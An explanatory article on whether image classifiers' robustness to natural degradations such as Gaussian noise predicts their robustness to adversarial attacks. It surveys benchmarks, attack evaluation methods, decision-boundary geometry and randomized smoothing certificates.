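# Does robustness to natural image degradation predict robustness to adversarial attack?

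## What are the two kinds of robustness, and what would it mean for one to predict the other?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "dog" or "ship". Most are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) come from training on many labelled pictures. These networks do very well on clean test pictures but noticeably worse on noisy, blurred, foggy or partly covered ones. Such changes are called natural degradations because nobody chose them to fool the model. The networks also fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model mislabel them.

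Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, but a link between them would be useful because one is much easier to measure. To measure accuracy on degraded pictures, researchers only have to run the model on many of them. Finding the worst small change to a picture is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for every case. If the easy measurement predicted the hard one, it would save a lot of work and expose many bad defenses.

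This research often uses two collections of pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet holds larger photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes.

### Two measures of one error set

Both kinds of robustness are properties of the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) call this the error set, E, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They assume that changing the picture doesn't change the right answer, so a noisy picture of a dog still counts as a dog.

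Corruption robustness is the probability that a model correctly classifies a picture drawn at random from a distribution q of degraded pictures, such as test pictures with random noise added. In symbols, it is P(x ∉ E) for x drawn from q, where E is the set of pictures the model gets wrong. This is an average-case measure, so a region of errors lowers it only by the probability that a degraded picture lands in that region.

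Adversarial robustness is the probability that a randomly drawn clean picture x has no error within distance ε, or P(d(x, E) > ε). Here d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. This is a worst-case measure, because a single error within ε fails the picture even if random noise would never hit it. A clean picture that the model already gets wrong has distance zero, so it fails too.

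A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker limited by it can alter every pixel as long as each changes only a little. In 2021 Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set the budgets that most papers now use in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. These budgets are a convention, and they are small enough that the true label should not change. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

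### Looking for the nearest error

Since nobody can compute d(x, E) exactly for a large network, researchers attack the model and see what they find. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the weights. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss. It then takes a step that way. If the step leaves the allowed region, the attack moves back to the closest allowed point, and then repeats the whole thing:

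x_next = Proj(x + α · g)

Here α is the step size, g is the steepest direction under the chosen norm, and Proj moves the result back inside the budget. Under the l-infinity norm, g is the sign of the gradient, so each value goes up or down by the same amount, and Proj clips any value that has moved too far.

If PGD finds a change within the budget that makes the model answer wrongly, the model is not robust on that image, but such a change may exist even when PGD fails to find it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on adversarial robustness, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

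A defense can weaken an attack without removing any errors, which is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a simple example. Multiplying all of a classifier's class scores by a large constant doesn't change which score is highest, so every decision stays the same and so does E. But the model's confidence in its answer now rounds to 100%, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. They found a published CIFAR-10 defense with this problem, and got a much more accurate estimate of its robustness just by dividing its scores by a constant. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on some form of hidden gradient.

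Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that rescaling the model's scores cannot flatten. The third searches for the smallest change that fools the model. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can get past some kinds of masking. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for nearly all of them. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than 10% lower.

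Even so, a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defense under test, would find. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defenses they took from leading conferences, although the inventors of nearly all of them had run their own adaptive evaluations. They concluded that nobody could automate this work. That now looks too strong, because Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *AutoAdvExBench* that agents built on the language models of the time broke 13% to 21% of real defenses by themselves. Tailored attacks are still needed. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) concerns defenses that add spare output classes. An ordinary attack stops once it has pushed the picture out of its true class and into a spare one, which does the defender no harm, so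 AutoAttack severely overestimates the robustness of these defenses.

Measuring accuracy in noise is a modest check on defenses against adversarial attack. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort the result. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defenses that stronger attacks had already broken and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, which is an independent random shift to every pixel value.

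Two training methods also recur throughout the literature. Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. At each step an attack such as PGD finds a high-loss version of each training picture, and the training then changes the weights to lower the loss on that version. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ is the weights, δ is any change within the budget, y is the true label and this E is an average over the training distribution, not the error set. Gaussian augmentation is much cheaper: add random Gaussian noise to the training pictures and train as usual. In the version that Ford and colleagues used, each picture gets its own noise level, drawn at random between zero and a set maximum.

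Adversarial training makes models partially robust to attack. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 l-infinity CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, and the most robust gets 93.6% of clean pictures right and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Tiny changes still make this model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right, on a dataset where ordinary networks classify clean pictures almost perfectly.

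### Scoring models on degraded pictures

The usual test of corruption robustness is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took the ImageNet validation pictures and applied 15 corruptions by computer, each at five severities:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
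| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10. The rules discourage training on these corruptions, because the aim is to test how well a model handles kinds of damage it has not seen in training.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich use an older network, AlexNet, as a baseline for each one. For each corruption, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the later ResNet-50 scores 76.7. But ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean pictures. A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts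 each network's clean error before dividing, so it measures only how much corruption increases a model's error. By that score, corruption robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. RobustBench simply reports average accuracy over all corruptions and severities.

These choices can change an answer, and so can details that look trivial. The public ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs. In tests by Ford and colleagues, a network trained with Gaussian augmentation classified 57% of images correctly when they added the most severe Gaussian noise directly, but only 10% when they used the public files for the same corruption.

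Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) point out in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no occlusion (an object partly hidden behind something), shifts or rotations. Its snow corruption covers parts of the picture, but none of its corruptions puts a solid object in front of the target or fills the scene with clutter, so a good ImageNet-C score is not direct evidence of robustness to either.

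The benchmark's age is also a problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the huge collections of web images used to train networks already include blur, noise and JPEG damage, so a high score may reflect familiarity with these kinds of damage more than an ability to handle new ones. Their replacement benchmark includes overlaid geometric shapes and pasted-on stickers, which are closer to clutter and occlusion.

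### How far apart the two tests look

A worst-case guarantee need not cover ordinary noise, because the two tests use different pictures. If they used the same pictures, the guarantee would cover ordinary noise as well.

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to a CIFAR-10 picture moves each value by only about a tenth of its range, but the picture has 3,072 values, so the l2 length of the whole change is close to σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The usual l2 attack budget is 0.5, so a typical noisy picture is about eleven times as far from the original as an attacker may go. The noise also exceeds the l-infinity budget of 8/255. Moving every value by the full 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, and noise at σ = 0.1 moves roughly three quarters of the values by more than 8/255.

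At these scales, neither kind of robustness logically guarantees the other, as two hypothetical classifiers show. Around a given clean picture, the first is right everywhere within distance 1 and wrong everywhere beyond it, so it withstands any attack with a budget of 0.5 but fails on practically every noisy version of the picture. The second is right everywhere except in a tiny ball that begins at distance 0.2 from the picture. Random noise will essentially never land in that ball, so the second classifier's accuracy in noise is near perfect, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can beat it.

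Nobody has trained a network with error sets as odd as these. If one kind of robustness does predict the other, it is because real error sets have a more regular shape, or because real training methods affect both measures at once. Showing either would require evidence about actual networks or further assumptions about E.

### Three senses of "predict"

People who say that one robustness predicts the other can mean quite different things.

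The claim that one kind of robustness predicts the other may be about a single picture. In that case, it means that a model's error rate on many noisy copies of the picture gives the distance from the picture to the nearest adversarial example. This is exactly true for a classifier with a flat decision boundary, and Ford and colleagues argue that it is nearly true for real networks.

The claim that one kind of robustness predicts the other may be about a population of models. One could test this by scoring a hundred networks on ImageNet-C and under AutoAttack, then checking whether the ones that do well on the first also do well on the second. This is the sense that matters to somebody choosing among existing models.

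The question may instead be about training. If an engineer changes the training so that the network handles degraded pictures better, does the network also become harder to attack? This is a question about cause and effect, so answering it takes an experiment in which only the training changes.

Evidence for one of these may not support another. A formula that links Gaussian noise to the nearest error for each picture gives no reason to expect that training on fog or partly hidden objects will move that error, because fog changes a picture in quite different directions from noise. A correlation across models may come from a common cause such as clean accuracy, since a network that is better at recognising dogs in clear pictures will tend to recognise more of them in fog too. A training method that raises both scores might do so through two separate mechanisms, in which case raising one score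 by a different method would leave the other unchanged.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes a small experiment on a series of image networks, each with a narrower internal bottleneck than the last. As the bottleneck narrowed, clean accuracy fell, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell with it, from 77.2% to 50.2%. Adversarial robustness was low in all of the networks, so the corruption score was useless for predicting it within this group. Little more can be concluded from the result, because in any comparison where every model does badly under attack, there is hardly any variation in adversarial robustness to predict.

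### Same phenomenon or independent attributes?

Two papers from 2019 take opposite positions in the dispute. Ford and colleagues hold that errors in noise and adversarial examples are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". In their view, adversarial examples are unsurprising, because a model that misclassifies some copies of an image with random noise added should also misclassify some copies that are close to the original. Work on either problem should therefore help with the other.

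Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent, because in their experiments training for either one brought no overall gain in the other. They tested other kinds of damage besides noise, including occlusion, colour changes, rotations and upside-down pictures. They also scored robustness differently, dividing accuracy on the damaged pictures by accuracy on the clean ones, so a less accurate model can outscore a more accurate one if its accuracy falls by a smaller proportion.

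Some of this disagreement disappears once the senses of "predict" are separated. The geometric argument of Ford and colleagues is about Gaussian noise and individual images, and they say the relationship is more complicated for other corruptions. The independence claim is about training, averaged over many kinds of corruption. But the two papers do conflict on adversarially trained networks. Both tested these networks on a broad set of degraded images, and Ford and colleagues reported an overall improvement while Laugros and colleagues found none.

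## Does the error rate in Gaussian noise fix the distance to the nearest adversarial example?

Ford and colleagues start their geometric argument with a classifier whose error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. A linear classifier that chooses between two classes has such an error set, and its error rate in Gaussian noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error.

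### When the boundary is flat

Let d be the l2 distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at right angles, so let w be the arrow of length 1 that points that way. If z is the noise, the noisy copy is an error exactly when z moves the picture at least d in the direction of w:

w · z ≥ d

The noise has n independent values, each with standard deviation σ. The product w · z is a weighted sum of those values, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussian values is itself Gaussian. Because w has length 1, the standard deviation of the sum is again σ. The other n − 1 directions drop out, since moving parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it. The error rate μ is therefore

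μ = P(w · z ≥ d) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away from the original, about 24 times as far. This gap is due to the number of dimensions, even though that number doesn't appear in the formula. Each extra pixel value makes the noise longer without increasing its movement along w. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary.

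So a linear classifier with a 1% error rate in this noise would fail under an attack with less than half the usual l2 budget of 0.5. This is why Ford and colleagues consider adversarial examples unsurprising.

Reducing the error rate pushes the boundary away very slowly:

| Error rate in noise at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.5 |
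| about 10⁻²³ | 1 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the nearest adversarial example by only 0.08. A distance of 1 requires an error rate near 10⁻²³, and confirming that by plain sampling would require classifying more than 10²³ noisy copies of a single image.

Stronger noise makes the measurement easier. At σ = 0.25, a nearest error at distance 0.5 corresponds to an error rate of 2.3%, which can be measured with a few thousand noisy copies. But this noise has a typical length of about 13.9, and the formula holds only if the boundary stays flat over that range.

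Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) also give a better way to sample in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They split one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. They measure how close each altered copy is to an error by subtracting the right class's score from the highest wrong class score. They keep the top tenth, duplicate these until they have as many copies as before, and move each one at random without letting its score drop below the cut-off for that tenth. Then they repeat the process. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by about a tenth, so estimating a probability of 10⁻²³ takes around 23 rounds.

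They tested the new method on a small network that predicts vehicle collisions, using 172 safety properties that each had at least one known violation. Plain sampling, with ten billion samples per property, found no violations for eight of the properties, while the new method found violations of all 172. It can therefore find errors that are too rare for plain sampling. But it uses the class scores to steer samples towards errors, which makes it closer to an attack than to a simple noise test.

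### Real networks against the formula

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far networks depart from the formula. For each test picture, they looked for the noise level at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then ran PGD to find the nearest error. If the error set were a half-space, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level, so all the pictures would fall on one straight line in a plot of distance against noise level.

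For most of the networks, the distance to the nearest error was about what it would be for a linear classifier with the same error rate in Gaussian noise. This was true of ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and of networks trained with Gaussian augmentation.

Each plotted point shows the medians of 50 pictures, so the fit is better evidence about typical pictures than about any particular one. PGD may also have missed some closer errors, and the search stopped at distance 1.

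For a single image, the nearest error can be much closer than the formula predicts. With noise at σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the poodle region. An attack aimed at that class reached it at 0.189, which is fairly close to the prediction. But an attack that could end in any class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, where the network labelled the image "indri" (a kind of lemur).

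With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) extends the half-space formula to this case by treating every boundary as flat and calculating the probability that the noise crosses none of them. This probability depends on the angles between the boundaries, because a noisy copy that crosses two of them counts as only one error.

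This makes the error rate a less precise guide to distance. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has nine flat boundaries around it. The total error rate is at least the rate for the nearest boundary alone and at most nine times that rate. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 then means the nearest error is between 0.23 and 0.31 away. With the 999 wrong classes of ImageNet, the upper end rises to 0.43. The two-class formula gives the smallest distance in the range, so with more classes it can underestimate the distance but not overestimate it.

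Han and colleagues checked their calculation against 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. It was accurate in weak noise and became less accurate as the noise grew, as one would expect if the boundary is nearly flat close to the picture and bends further out. For networks they trained to be more robust, the calculation stayed accurate up to higher noise levels.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line that Ford and colleagues drew, because its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise implied. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation each raised both the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but Gaussian augmentation raised the noise level more and adversarial training raised the distance more. Ranking these two networks by their performance in noise would therefore put them in the wrong order for resistance to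 attack.

The formula fails altogether for one adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. The network was trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and it resisted small l-infinity changes well. But its accuracy in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues also tested both networks in pepper noise, where its accuracy was 27.5% and the ordinary network's was 81.4%.

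This is because MNIST pictures are almost entirely black and white, so a network can learn to apply a threshold to each pixel. If it treats every value below 0.5 as black, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot turn any black pixel white. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 has no such limit and pushes about one black pixel in twenty over the threshold. The decision boundary of such a network is not even roughly flat.

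### A theorem for every error set, but not for clean pictures

A related result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the shape of the error set. It is the Gaussian version of an older result, that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes enclosing a given area. The Gaussian version compares all error sets that noise hits with the same probability μ. When each set is enlarged to include every point within distance ε of it, a half-space gains the least probability.

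For an error set E of any shape, then,

P(a noisy copy is within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

If ε equals −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), the right-hand side is Φ(0), or one half. So when μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5.

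The inequality concerns the distance from the noisy copies to the error set, but an ordinary attack starts from the clean picture, whose distance from the error set the theorem doesn't limit at all. In high dimensions the clean picture is very different from a typical noisy copy. It sits at the centre of the distribution, and on CIFAR-10 practically all of the copies are about 5.54 away from it. Ford and colleagues observed a link between errors in noise and adversarial examples for clean pictures, but errors in noise logically imply adversarial examples only for noisy pictures.

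They also tested how close real networks come to the limit. For each test picture, they made 1,000 noisy copies, attacked each one with PGD and took the median distance to the adversarial examples it found. All five of their networks were already close to the largest distance the theorem allows. For a network this close to the limit, the distance can increase much only if the error rate in noise falls. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did increase the distance, mostly by lowering the error rate in noise.

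### Two error sets that break the formula

The two hypothetical classifiers described earlier also show how badly the formula can fail. One has a tiny ball of errors near the picture, and the other is wrong everywhere beyond a certain distance. The numbers here are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1.

Suppose the ball has radius 0.1 and begins 0.2 from the clean picture. The noise could land in it only if its length were 0.4 or less, and the chance of that is below 10⁻²⁸⁰⁰. From an error rate this small, the half-space formula would put the nearest error more than 11 away. The splitting method of Webb and colleagues would not help either, because it treats any probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero. They acknowledge that it can miss nearby errors of this kind.

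Now suppose that the classifier is wrong everywhere beyond distance 5 from the clean picture. It labels fewer than one noisy copy in ten trillion correctly, although an attacker would need ten times the usual budget to cause any error. The formula gives a negative distance here, because a half-space that contained such a large share of the noisy copies would also contain the clean picture.

An appendix to *PixelDefend* (2017) describes a classifier a little like this last one. It starts with a CIFAR-10 network that gets 92.0% of clean pictures right, and 87.3% after small random changes. A separate model measures how unusual each picture is, and the combined classifier returns a random label whenever the picture is too unusual. Accuracy on clean pictures falls only slightly, to about 90.6%, but accuracy on the randomly altered pictures falls to about 11.0%, which shows that a classifier can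 do well on clean pictures and still do badly in noise. Unlike the invented classifier, this one does have errors close to the original pictures, because the random changes are small.

The formula fails for the invented error sets because their boundaries are curved. The surface of the small ball curves away from the clean picture, so noise that moves sideways misses it. The surface at distance 5 curves around the picture, so noise reaches it in nearly every direction. Assuming that the nearest boundary is flat rules out both cases. A flat boundary extends far enough sideways for noise to cross it at a predictable rate, and the errors found in noise belong to a region that reaches back towards the clean picture. Without some assumption of this kind, the error rate of an unmodified network is compatible with almost any distance to the nearest adversarial example. Randomized smoothing derives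 a guarantee from accuracy in noise, but only by changing the classifier.

The boundary needn't be perfectly flat, but in thousands of dimensions small bends add up. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits a bend. At a sideways distance u from its closest point, a boundary with curvature κ has moved about κu²/2 away from the flat one. Noise moves a picture by about σ in each of n − 1 sideways directions at once, so the average shift of the boundary is about

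½ (n − 1) σ² × (average curvature)

For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, the shift in the boundary is 15.4 times the average curvature. A small piece of a sphere of radius 100 would look flat, but its curvature of 0.01 shifts the boundary by 0.15, two thirds of the 0.23 in the worked example. However, positive and negative curvatures cancel, and strong curvature in a handful of directions makes little difference to an average over three thousand.

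### From worst-case changes to random ones

Conversely, the distance to the nearest error can be used to work out how much random noise a classifier will tolerate. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) did this in *Robustness of classifiers*, three years before Ford and colleagues' paper. They pick a random direction and move the picture along it until the label changes. If the boundary is flat, the picture moves a distance of order √n times d, the distance to the nearest error.

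The square root appears because only a small part of a random direction points toward the boundary. A random arrow of length 1 has n components whose squares add up to 1, so a typical component, including the one along w, is about 1/√n. Moving a distance t along the arrow brings the picture only about t/√n closer to the boundary, so t has to be about d√n to reach it. The factor √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet pictures of the usual size. The estimate d√n is only good to an order of magnitude, because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary, and reaching it along them takes a much longer move.

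Between one random direction and a full attack lies what Fawzi and colleagues call the semi-random regime. Somebody picks m directions at random, and the attacker may combine them in any way but use no others. About √(m/n) of w lies within those directions, so the smallest successful change has a length of about

d × √(n/m)

When m equals n this is an ordinary attack, and when m is 1 it is random noise. The cases in between are worrying because the square root falls quickly as m grows. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions, or about 31 random patterns on CIFAR-10, needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one available to an unrestricted attacker. Fawzi and colleagues also fooled a network with non-random patterns, using a faint mixture of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered picture looked the same as the original.

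The same result holds for curved boundaries that are flat enough. Each point on the boundary between two classes has a largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and fits entirely on that side. Let R be the smallest radius among all these balls, so that a larger R means a flatter boundary. The proof requires R to be at least 5d × n/m, and somewhat more when m is small. With d = 0.23 on CIFAR-10, R must be at least about 116 if the attacker has 1% of the dimensions. The requirement is strictest for a single random direction, the case that matters for noise, where R must be more than 3,500.

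Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures for each. The measured lengths were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. This is close agreement, but the smallest share of dimensions tested was 1%, which on ImageNet still leaves an attacker about 1,500 directions to combine. The researchers could not measure R itself in so many dimensions, so they judged flatness from two-dimensional slices.

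In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) tested fully random noise. Their condition is also easier to meet, because the boundary only has to lie between two parallel planes near the point closest to the image, however rough it is between them. For 200 ImageNet images, they predicted how strong several kinds of uniform noise had to be before a network changed its label on 1.5% of the noisy copies, and the predictions were close to the measured values.

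Their results also cover Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Noise that mostly avoids the direction w causes few errors however near the boundary is, so the error rate gives the distance only if one also knows how much of the noise points along w. They tried noise that fell only on nearly white pixels. The √n rule held to within a factor of two for most pictures, but some pictures with a lot of white tolerated more noise than the rule predicted. They suspect this is because white pixels are often background.

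The same geometry can support a much gloomier conclusion about noise tests. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, draw random changes from a ball of radius δ around a picture that is d away from a flat boundary. They prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − d²/δ²)^(n/2)

Even if δ is ten times d, this comes to about one in ten million for CIFAR-10. A tester could easily see no errors and conclude that the picture was safe. This doesn't contradict Ford and colleagues, who start from noise strong enough to cause errors. If 1% of noisy copies fail and the boundary is flat, there is an error nearby. If none of 2,000 copies fail at σ = 0.1, a flat boundary only implies that the nearest error is probably more than 0.3 away. Showing that it is probably beyond the attack budget of 0.5 would take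 about ten million copies without an error.

Sutton and colleagues also trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, found a small successful attack on about 90% of the test pictures, and gave each of those pictures 2,000 random changes. At least one change caused an error on only 2.6% of the pictures when the changes were up to five times as large as the attack, and on 41% when they were up to ten times as large.

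They take this as support for their theory, but 41% is far too many for a flat boundary. By their own bound, 2,000 tries should have found an error in about one picture in 5,000. Either these boundaries curve around the pictures or the simple attack they used often missed the nearest error. A small miss would be enough, since a flat boundary would produce roughly one error in every 2,000 tries if the nearest errors were at about 60% of the distance the attack found.

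### How flat are real boundaries?

Direct measurements suggest that the boundaries are flat in most directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that the great majority of curvatures near natural images are close to zero. A few directions are strongly curved, and these tend to be the same from image to image. This fits the half-space formula well, because noise spreads over all directions and a few curved ones hardly affect it.

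In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. In most cases the boundary also stayed close in the directions in between, at least where they could measure it within the range of valid pixel values. If the only error near a picture were one small ball, as in the example above, they would have found a close boundary point in the first direction and no close ones in the others. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated pockets. They searched only a small part of the 3,072 dimensions, but that is enough to rule out a single tiny ball as the explanation for this pattern.

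They also found that the boundary curves more in adversarial directions than in random ones. A formula based on a flat boundary should therefore be more accurate for noise than close to an adversarial example.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, which should make the half-space formula fit better, yet the adversarially trained network fitted worst in the tests by Ford and colleagues. The number of wrong classes nearby may be part of the reason. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Paiton and colleagues found a more even mix of wrong classes around each picture after adversarial training. Several boundaries at similar distances add to the errors in noise without bringing the nearest one closer, so the error rate in noise would make the network look more vulnerable to attack than it is. With nine flat boundaries, the nearest could be up to about a third farther away than the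 formula predicts. Nobody seems to have checked whether that is enough to account for the gap.

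## Can accuracy in noise be turned into a guarantee against attack?

For an unmodified network, the error rate in noise gives the distance to the nearest error only if the boundary is nearly flat. Randomized smoothing removes that condition by changing the classifier. It starts from any network f, the base classifier. To classify a picture x, it adds Gaussian noise to x many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the label that f gives most often. This majority vote is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier g:

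g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + z) = c)

Here z is noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer everywhere within a certain l2 distance of x, whatever the shape of f's error set. If pA is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB is the probability of the runner-up, that distance is

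R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Suppose σ is 0.5, and f labels 99% of the noisy copies "dog" and 1% "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R is about 1.16. No attack with an l2 norm below R can change g's answer, and this includes every attack within the usual l2 limit of 0.5.

### Why the vote holds

Changing the picture by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. With two classes, the attack succeeds if f mislabels at least half of the moved cloud. But the two clouds overlap, so if f mislabels very little of the original cloud, it can mislabel only a limited share of the moved one.

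To find that limit, imagine that the attacker may also design f, as long as f mislabels no more than 1 − pA of the original cloud. The best design puts the errors where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this ratio of densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible error set is therefore a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.) The share of the moved cloud that f still labels correctly is then at least

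Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ)

This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σ Φ⁻¹(pA). In the example, an attack of length 0.5 can cut the vote for "dog" from 99% to 90.8% at worst. With more classes, the same argument limits the runner-up's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + |δ|/σ), and R is the attack length at which the two limits are equal.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest distance that pA and pB alone can guarantee. For any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same two probabilities would make g switch its answer. Earlier guarantees for the same kind of vote were smaller. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared the clouds using the Rényi divergence, a more general measure of the difference between distributions. In the example, its formula guarantees a distance of about 0.95.

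The theorem holds even for the two invented classifiers for which the half-space formula failed. If f has a tiny ball of errors close to the picture, practically no noisy copies land in it, so it has almost no effect on the vote. If f is wrong everywhere beyond distance 5 from the picture and σ is 0.1, nearly all the votes are wrong and g mislabels the clean picture, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

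### The same expression in three results

When pB = 1 − pA, the radius simplifies to σ Φ⁻¹(pA). If μ = 1 − pA is the error rate in noise, this equals −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), the expression in the half-space formula and the isoperimetric inequality.

| Result | Distance | Compared with −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | from the clean picture to the nearest error | equal |
| Isoperimetric inequality | from a noisy copy to f's nearest error (median) | no larger |
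| Randomized smoothing | from the clean picture to the nearest change in g's answer | no smaller |

The upper and lower bounds don't conflict, because they start from different points and concern different classifiers. They have the same value because a half-space is the extreme case in both proofs. Suppose that an error set E has probability μ under the noise. Enlarging E by ε in every direction adds at least as much probability as it would for a half-space. Sliding E by ε in a single direction, which is equivalent to moving the cloud the opposite way, adds at most as much. For a half-space, enlarging it and sliding it towards the cloud both bring the flat boundary closer by ε. So

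P(E after sliding) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ) ≤ P(E after enlarging)

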